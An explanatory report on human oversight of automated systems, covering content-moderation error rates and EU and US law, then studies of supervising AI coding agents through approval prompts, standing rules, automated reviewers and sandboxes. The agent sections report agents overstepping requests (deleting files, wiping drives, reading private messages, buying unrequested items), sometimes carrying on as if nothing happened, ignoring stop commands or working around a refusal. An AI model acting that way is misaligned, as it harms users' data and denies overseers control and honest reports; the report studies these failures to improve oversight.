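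The best-known outside body is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on posts on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations. In one early case, software removed a Brazilian Instagram post that showed nipples to illustrate the symptoms of breast cancer, which Meta's rules allowed. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, and the Board blamed the removal on a "lack of proper human oversight".

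A mistake in matching can spread much further. Meta wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed copies wherever it found them. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up a case about it.

### Why speech is a special case

Moderating a post can require context that the post itself doesn't contain, whereas a benefit office can usually decide a claim from facts in a file. The same words can be a threat, a song lyric, a joke between friends or a journalist's quotation. People who object to abuse often repeat it, so a system trained to find abusive words will also flag their posts.

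Delay does harm both when a platform is restoring a wrongly removed post and when it is taking down a harmful one. A call to a protest is useless if the platform restores it the day after the protest. An intimate image that stays up overnight may reach the victim's employer and thousands of strangers, and nobody can recall every copy.

People also change what they write when they expect a platform or a government to punish it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Moderation and appeal records don't capture it, because they cover only what people posted. A platform may therefore have few wrongful removals because its software is accurate or because its users have learned to avoid certain subjects.

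### A billion posts and a filter that is right 99% of the time

Suppose people upload a billion posts and 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. A filter that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of post removes 990,000 of the violations. It also removes 1% of the other 999 million posts, or about 10 million, so about 91% of its removals are wrong.

Throughout the table, the filter catches 99% of violations, and only its accuracy on permitted posts varies. The last column assumes that a moderator checks each flagged post before it is removed, and is right 90% of the time on both violating and permitted posts.

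| Accuracy on permitted posts | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong | Share wrong with a moderator's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 990,000 | 9,990,000 | 91% | 53% |
| **99.9%** | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% | 10% |
| **99.99%** | 990,000 | 99,900 | 9% | 1% |

Human review is a poor remedy for the filter in the first row. At 30 seconds a post, checking its 11 million flags would take about 91,500 hours, a week's work for about 2,600 people, and more than half of the removals would still be wrong. Improving the filter's accuracy on permitted posts to 99.99% would help much more, and would cut the number of flags to about 1.1 million.

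A platform can also run the same filter only on posts that users report, which are more likely to break the rules. If users report a million posts and 10% of them break the rules, the 99% filter removes 99,000 violations and 9,000 permitted posts, so only about 8% of its removals are wrong. However, somebody has to see a harmful post before anyone can report it.

Real platforms do better than the first row, largely because they require a high score before removing anything. Meta said in January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, and it then raised the confidence level its software had to reach under most rules. By its own count, mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and graphic violence became slightly more common on Facebook, which is the usual trade-off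 when an organisation changes only its threshold.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), software may make the first decision alone, and users get most of their rights afterwards. When a service removes or restricts a post, including by reducing its reach, Article 17 requires it to send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the rule and the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

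Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), services publish these reports at least once a year, and the largest platforms and search engines do so twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026.

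An accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. The platform in the first row of the table could report that its filter is 99% accurate even though nine in ten removals are wrong. Readers need to know what share of removals are correct. Meta has published this figure for part of 2025, reporting above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The DSA does not set a minimum time for reviewing each complaint or list what the staff member must see, so staff could approve automated decisions without properly checking them.

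The European Commission found provisionally in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, so staff who handle appeals may have had little to consider besides the post. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has agreed to add a text box and let people attach up to three files. It will also put the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out. The text box may be important because a moderator often cannot tell a joke from a threat without the author's explanation.

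In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Stroebele Romero (2026) objects that the commitments leave other problems unsolved, including unjustified account suspensions.

Under Article 21, a user can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to engage in good faith but does not have to accept the result.

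The Commission itself enforces the DSA's strictest duties, which apply to services used by at least 10% of the EU's population each month. It can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms, and ChatGPT to the list of search engines. Courts have not yet settled whether users can sue a platform directly for breaking the DSA. Someone who earns a living through an account may have another way to challenge a suspension, because an automated one could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Dutch authority found with Uber's drivers.

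### What appeals reveal about errors

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

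Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it examined the disputed content in 2,907 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases.

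None of these percentages is the overall error rate, because only some people appeal, as with the disability appeals in *Mathews*. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 1% of the others do, it receives 5,000 valid appeals and 9,000 invalid ones. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 36%. If appealing becomes easier and 3% of the others appeal, the reversal rate drops to 16%, although the true error rate is still 10%.

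TikTok reinstated about 7.5 million videos in a quarter when it removed 189 million, or roughly 4%. That is much lower than the 30% reversal rate in the EU, but the 4% is a share of all removals, including those nobody challenged. Measuring the actual error rate requires random samples of both removed posts and posts left up.

Reversals can still show a platform which rules it applies badly and where to look first. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and with 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods.

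Account suspensions are the weakest part of the system. They made up 44% of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe could accept, more than 5,000 in all, yet platforms supplied the content for fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in about 35% of those cases. When a user wins by default, the platform can ignore the decision, and Appeals Centre Europe does not get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. Its decisions took 65 days on average. One photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of a nude photograph that complied with Facebook's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

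An outside body reviewing a moderation decision normally checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions instead of responding to reports of illegal content. Users can therefore win a dispute over what a rule means much more easily than one over whether the platform should have it. The DSA leaves some room for the second kind of dispute because it requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms.

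### Filtering before publication

An upload filter blocks a post before anyone can read it or defend it. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged governments not to require proactive filtering, which he considered "likely to amount to pre-publication censorship". In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive that in practice requires some proactive filtering. Its Article 17 makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that rightholders have identified.

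Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty in the EU copyright directive. In its April 2022 judgment in case C-401/19, the Court agreed that large platforms could hardly comply without automatic filters, and that this limits freedom of expression. It still upheld the duty because the directive contains safeguards. Rightholders must first supply the necessary information about their works. Users must be able to rely on exceptions such as quotation and parody, and to have a human review their complaints.

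The Court also limited what a government can demand. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would have to make an independent assessment to know that the material was unlawful. A program can very reliably recognise ten seconds of a song, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the clip is part of a parody.

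The judgment leaves open how many mistakes "adequately" allows. Even the best filter in the table would block 99,900 permitted posts in a billion, and a court could treat that as an excellent error rate or as 99,900 violations of a right. Germany's law is more practical. It presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of film or music combined with other material, and generally keeps them online while the platform decides a dispute. This protects most quotations without requiring software to interpret them, though a rightholder may lose some control in the meantime.

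In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a commercial news site could be liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even without a complaint from the victim. Kaye's objection is strongest where legality depends on context, and much weaker for a copy of an image that a court or the person in it has already identified.

### Victims' need for speed and platforms' own speech

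The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

There is a strong case for a deadline, because the harm grows as the image stays up and is copied, and the victim should not have to prove her case in court while strangers download it. Hash matching suits the second part of the duty well, since it looks for copies of a known image.

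However, the Act does not require platforms to tell the uploader or offer an appeal, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a platform expects a $50,000 penalty for keeping an image it should have removed, and a loss of $5 in goodwill for removing one it should have kept. It saves money by granting any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being valid (5 ÷ 50,000). Someone could exploit this to get news photographs or satire removed by falsely reporting them as intimate images. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported the Act's criminal provisions but warned that people could misuse its removal process.

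When an image is plainly intimate, it seems right to remove it first and hear the uploader later, because taking down a lawful image for a few days usually does little harm. The Act's main flaw is that it provides no appeal, even though an appeal would not slow any of these removals.

US law gives platforms wide freedom over everything else. Because the First Amendment restrains governments, platforms can invoke it against the state, but users generally cannot invoke it against platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is protected expression. The laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions, and a court could strike down that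 requirement if it burdened the platforms' expression too heavily. An American version of the DSA's statements of reasons might therefore face a constitutional challenge that the European one does not.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in that case whether a person makes an expressive choice protected by the First Amendment when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what that means. The majority did not decide this. If courts come to require such a choice by a person, platforms would have a new reason to keep people in charge of the rules, though they might also have reason to exaggerate how much those people do.

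### Governments that screen people's posts

A government can use the same kinds of software to identify people by their views. State Department rules introduced in 2019 require nearly all visa applicants to register the social media handles they used in the previous five years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio*. In October 2025 three labour unions sued over what they describe as a much broader programme. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), a case summary by the digital rights group that represents the unions, alleges that officials use AI and other automated tools to monitor lawful speech by noncitizens legally in the country. FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs* reports that the complaint refers to "AI-assisted reviews" and to contracts with technology firms for tools that collect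 and analyse posts.

The more of a person's posts software screens, the more likely it is to flag at least one by mistake. If software looking for threats of violence correctly clears 99.9% of harmless posts, and its errors are independent, someone with 500 harmless posts has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). An official who sees only the flagged post will miss the other 499, which might have explained it.

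Some of the harm occurs even when nothing is flagged. According to EFF, union members told their unions that they had deleted posts or whole accounts and avoided rallies, and one did not report a wage theft claim for fear of the surveillance. One side in a lawsuit gathered these reports, but they describe the behaviour a chilling effect would produce.

The government argued that the unions had no standing, or right to bring the case, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected that argument on 1 October 2026. The ruling, which EFF (2026) called a victory, settled only standing and jurisdiction, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. No court has yet decided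 whether the alleged programme is lawful.

Other courts have ruled on government action against people for their views. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, a student newspaper and a noncitizen student challenged two legal provisions that allow the government to revoke visas and deport people. The judge held both unconstitutional on 28 August 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*. She had accepted in an earlier order that self-censorship out of a well-founded fear is itself an injury. PBS's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* describes evidence that noncitizens had left the newspaper, withheld articles and asked for anonymity.

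In July 2026 another federal judge temporarily blocked a State Department policy supposedly aimed at censorship. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the policy probably targeted people unlawfully for their views and their work on content moderation.

These rulings do not depend on how accurately anyone identified the speakers. If the purpose is to punish lawful opinions, better software will find more people whom the government has no right to punish, and having an official carefully confirm each match will not make the punishment lawful. Green's red lines make more sense for this kind of use than a better review process does.

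Winning such a case may still leave people unprotected. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Boston ruled in September 2025 that the policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian advocacy violated the First Amendment, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *In landmark ruling, federal court says Trump administration violated First Amendment* reports. In January 2026 he set the policy aside and gave members of two academic associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeals court suspended that extra protection, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio*, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. Protecting only the associations' members is also a problem, as ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* points out, because the associations would have to give the government their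 membership lists to claim the protection, and the government could use the lists to identify whose posts to read.

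## Supervising AI agents that take actions

An AI agent may take a hundred actions on a single request, whereas a moderation system makes one decision about a post that a reviewer can also look at. Someone who looks only at the agent's finished work may never learn about most of its actions. Supervising an agent therefore means controlling what it does as it works, often while the person who gave it the task is busy with something else.

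### Many small actions, some of them invisible

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical task. An employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor from a photo of each receipt, chooses a category and files the expense. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it can look up the expense policy. It plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs help.

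An employee who uses an AI agent chooses the goal but few of the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programming. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 10 actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100.

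Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the result. An agent that fixes a bug may read a file of passwords or delete data along the way, and a developer could check every line of the corrected code without finding any sign of this.

The damage may also be permanent by the time anyone looks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues' *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, including agents that wiped whole drives. Of the cases where the report showed whether the owner could recover from the harm, 40% were unrecoverable. In most cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People tend to report disasters, so these figures don't measure how common such harm is.

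Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because an AI model did the classifying and could not always tell real actions from tests. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

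### What each arrangement asks of the person

Products usually combine several of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval of each action** | The agent shows a permission prompt and waits | Judge each action, often in the middle of other work | Attention fades |
| **Standing rules** | The person decides in advance what the agent may always do, may never do, or must ask about | Foresee the cases a rule will cover | Broad rules let harm through, and narrow ones leave many prompts |
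| **Automated review** | Another AI model checks actions and blocks the ones that look dangerous or unauthorised | Set its limits, settle exceptions and check its mistakes | It can misjudge what the person wanted |
| **Sandbox** | The agent works in a closed-off part of the computer | Decide what to put inside | Useful work often needs something outside |
| **Interruption** | The agent runs while the person watches | Notice a problem in time | The action may be over first, and agents do not always obey a stop command |

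People can supervise an agent by approving each action (human in the loop) or by watching it work, ready to stop it (human on the loop). When they use rules and sandboxes instead, they do most of their work before the task begins.

Each arrangement involves finer choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a prompt can cover one action, a batch of related actions or a whole plan, and that some systems let people edit an action as well as approve or reject it.

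In practice, people mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents, 52% checked the result at the end and 51% set limits beforehand. About 40% sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

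Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

The only way to find out whether people notice a dangerous command is to show them one. A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The 39% figure for plans does not prove that people read them closely either, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

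Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using a research vendor and 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

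Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. The automated reviewer's block rate did not change with session length, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise.

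The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a typical tester to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the share blocked by little more than half a percentage point.

The study has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and someone whose own files were at risk might have checked more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers leave it running longer.

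A clearly dangerous command is also an easier test than much real work, where the danger may depend on what the user meant. A user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the copies of a project on their own computer, and the agent might delete the shared ones too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than someone wanted. The automated reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

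Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems an organisation and its customers depend on). In its earlier account, it called automated review "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems.

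### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules might reduce fatigue, because a person answers a question once instead of fifty times. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

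One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only on actions that an AI model referred to it. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
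| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Total time, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| **Overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Overreach prompts approved** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people personally approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

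The problem is clearest in the rules on private information. Every action of this kind in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that all these actions would be overreach, and someone who may want help finding an old message next week has a reason not to choose "never".

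Yan's data cannot show why people who wrote rules approved so many of the prompts they saw. Their own rules had already removed some actions, so they saw slightly different prompts from the other groups. Yan also recruited extra people only for this group, though the result was similar without them.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people whose rules required their approval let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. That explanation seems less convincing for the 17 people, out of 23 asked, who let the assistant read private messages.

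In the group with the AI model, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, who then approved 46% of them. Identifying overreach may therefore achieve little if the next step is another approval prompt. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the automated reviewer blocks an action itself.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs. A company that surveys its users about control could therefore get reassuring answers from people who fail to stop most of an agent's overreach.

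### What experienced users do

Users supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when it matters.

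The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises instead that experienced users do not intervene much more often. That caution seems right. Part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt.

Most interruptions also seem meant to steer the agent rather than prevent harm. The most common reason in Anthropic's data was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent may be a good way to notice that it is solving the wrong problem, but it is much less effective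 at preventing a deletion that finishes before the person can read the command.

Developers' care in reviewing code does not seem to carry over to approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

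Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show what caused the gap, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the dangers will make them read approval prompts.

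These answers are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it can be sensible. People may also overstate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, far more than the 13.6% of testers who blocked the dangerous command. About a third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

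Many users switch off the permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### Approving plans and matching permission to consequence

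One response is to ask people about the plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before the agent carries it out. This fits how people already work with the agent, since they make most of the planning decisions in Anthropic's data. It also replaces dozens of questions about technical steps with one that the user is usually better able to answer.

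But a plan cannot list everything the agent will encounter. "Remove outdated files" may seem sensible to both the plan's writer and its reader, even if they have different files in mind. The agent therefore needs to contact the user again when it departs from the plan or when the stakes rise. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

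Another response is to ask for human approval only for actions with serious consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

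A simple calculation shows why consequences matter so much. The value of a prompt is roughly:

chance the action is dangerous × chance that only the person would stop it × cost of the harm

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the harm would cost $5,000, and an approval prompt takes ten seconds of a person's time, worth about 17 cents. If nothing else checks the agent's actions and people stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones, each prompt is worth about 68 cents, which is more than it costs. If an automated reviewer already checks the actions and people stop only another 0.6% of the dangerous ones, each prompt is worth about 3 cents. But if the harm would cost $500,000, each prompt is worth about $3 even with the automated reviewer. Each prompt also seems to make people less attentive to the next, so its full cost is more than 17 cents.

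People already make such distinctions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. More than half said they would never grant full administrative control of the computer, and 62% said the same of access to sensitive data.

At work, however, the freedom agents get varies more with the developer than with the task. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about 28% of this variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for about 2%. They suggest that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person's habits.

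Yan suggests that software could also learn narrower rules from people's decisions. After a user approves several messages to the same colleague, for example, it could offer to allow all messages to that colleague and keep asking about messages to strangers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and should not by itself count as a preference. Asking the user to confirm the new rule partly addresses this problem, but a tired user may confirm it as automatically as they approved the messages. Proposing rules at the start of the day would be safer than proposing them after dozens of prompts.

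Even when good rules govern each action, an agent can combine permitted actions to do something forbidden. Suppose a caseworker lets her agent read client files and email a housing charity, but forbids it to share medical details outside the office. The agent reads a file, writes a summary that includes the client's diagnosis, and emails it to the charity. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking where information came from, so that the approval screen can show what the next action would do in combination with earlier ones. Far fewer unsafe actions went ahead when the paper's monitor could block them.

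### Showing effects and making them reversible

Permission prompts usually show a command, but a person may be unable to tell what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine instruction to build a program. Unknown to the user, the project includes a malicious third-party component that reads a private security key and changes the computer's settings during the build. The prompt shows only the routine instruction, so even a careful reviewer would approve it, and training people to read prompts more closely would not help.

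A better approval screen would list the files an action will change and the people who will receive something. Wu and colleagues found that developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review. This may be because the comparison gives them something specific to look at. No one has yet tested whether previewing an action's effects improves approval decisions, which Wu and colleagues list as a question for future studies.

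The system can also hold back the agent's changes until a person has seen them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system in which the agent works as if its changes were real, but the original files stay untouched until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent can see what the command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and needed less of the user's attention.

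This replaces many small questions about what the agent will do with one question about what it has done, which is usually easier to answer. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password, so Zhong and colleagues' system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files. For actions that the system can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user again vetoes actions instead of approving them, which is acceptable when an action they fail to cancel takes only a few minutes to repair.

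Refusals can be ambiguous too. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in another way. The person could not tell whether the new method respected the refusal. It may have been harmless, since an agent that cannot use one file can often finish the job without it. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

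### Handing approval to another AI

One objection to automated review is that it removes the human. Most of the agent's actions now go ahead if the person does nothing, so by Baum and Laux's test the person is no longer in the loop for them. The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if one company trained both.

Defenders can reply that people still oversee the rules and the exceptions. They decide which actions the reviewer must always block, which systems count as trusted, and what happens when the reviewer and the agent reach a deadlock. In Claude Code, a blocked agent may look for a safer method or ask the user, and after repeated blocks the system returns to manual approval. The user answers fewer questions, and a larger share of them concern real problems.

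The tester study supports much of this reply. People who had to approve each action blocked few dangerous commands, so replacing them with an automated reviewer sacrificed little protection.

The reply is weaker if nobody does the new job. A user who has never looked at the reviewer's rules is not overseeing them. Only one in five developers logs or audits actions, which suggests that few people check what got through. Yan's participants also approved almost half of the overreach that the AI model flagged for them, so we can't assume that people handle exceptions well just because there are fewer of them. An exception should at least come with the reason for the block and a description of what the action would do.

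Many blocked actions will still be false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of the others. The reviewer will block about 2 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. A user who learns that most blocks are mistaken may start to override them by habit, which is a milder form of approval fatigue. The agent can often find another way without involving the user, which helps.

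Approving each step is even harder when agents delegate, and nobody could usefully do it for ten agents at once. Claude Code can already hand parts of a task to several agents that work at the same time, and Anthropic says it is still exploring how people can follow and steer such work. One person could instead check the plan, limit what each agent can access and inspect a random sample of the actions afterwards.

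Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes personally, even though it found that people block few dangerous commands. The advice and the finding are compatible if people do better when they expect an important decision and have time for it. The study did not test this, because its testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, and none was given just one important change and an hour to check it.

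## Stopping a system, taking over from it and keeping human skill

Even a reviewer who notices a dangerous action in time needs a way to stop it. Someone then has to do the software's work, which is difficult for people who have not done it for months.

### What a stop requires

A working stop has four parts. The first is a trigger for using it, such as an error rate above a set limit. The second is someone on duty with the authority to act without first getting a manager's approval. The third is a stop mechanism outside the system's control, so that the system cannot bypass or disable it. The fourth is a safe state, in which the system can remain without doing serious harm while people decide what to do next. The AI Act requires a safe stop for high-risk systems, but designers have to work out what "safe" means for each one.

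| | Airliner's autopilot | Tool that ranks head scans by urgency | Payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Instruments that disagree | A missed bleed, or far fewer alerts than usual | A burst of duplicate payments |
| **Who can stop it** | Either pilot | The radiologist on duty | The shift manager |
| **Mechanism** | A disconnect switch | A setting in the hospital's scan list that the tool cannot change | A block on the link to the banking network |
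| **Safe state** | Steady flight with a pilot in control | Scans sorted by the referring doctor's view of urgency | No new payments, and every started payment completed or reversed |

None of these safe states consists of simply switching the system off. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The aircraft could still fly, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until it stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

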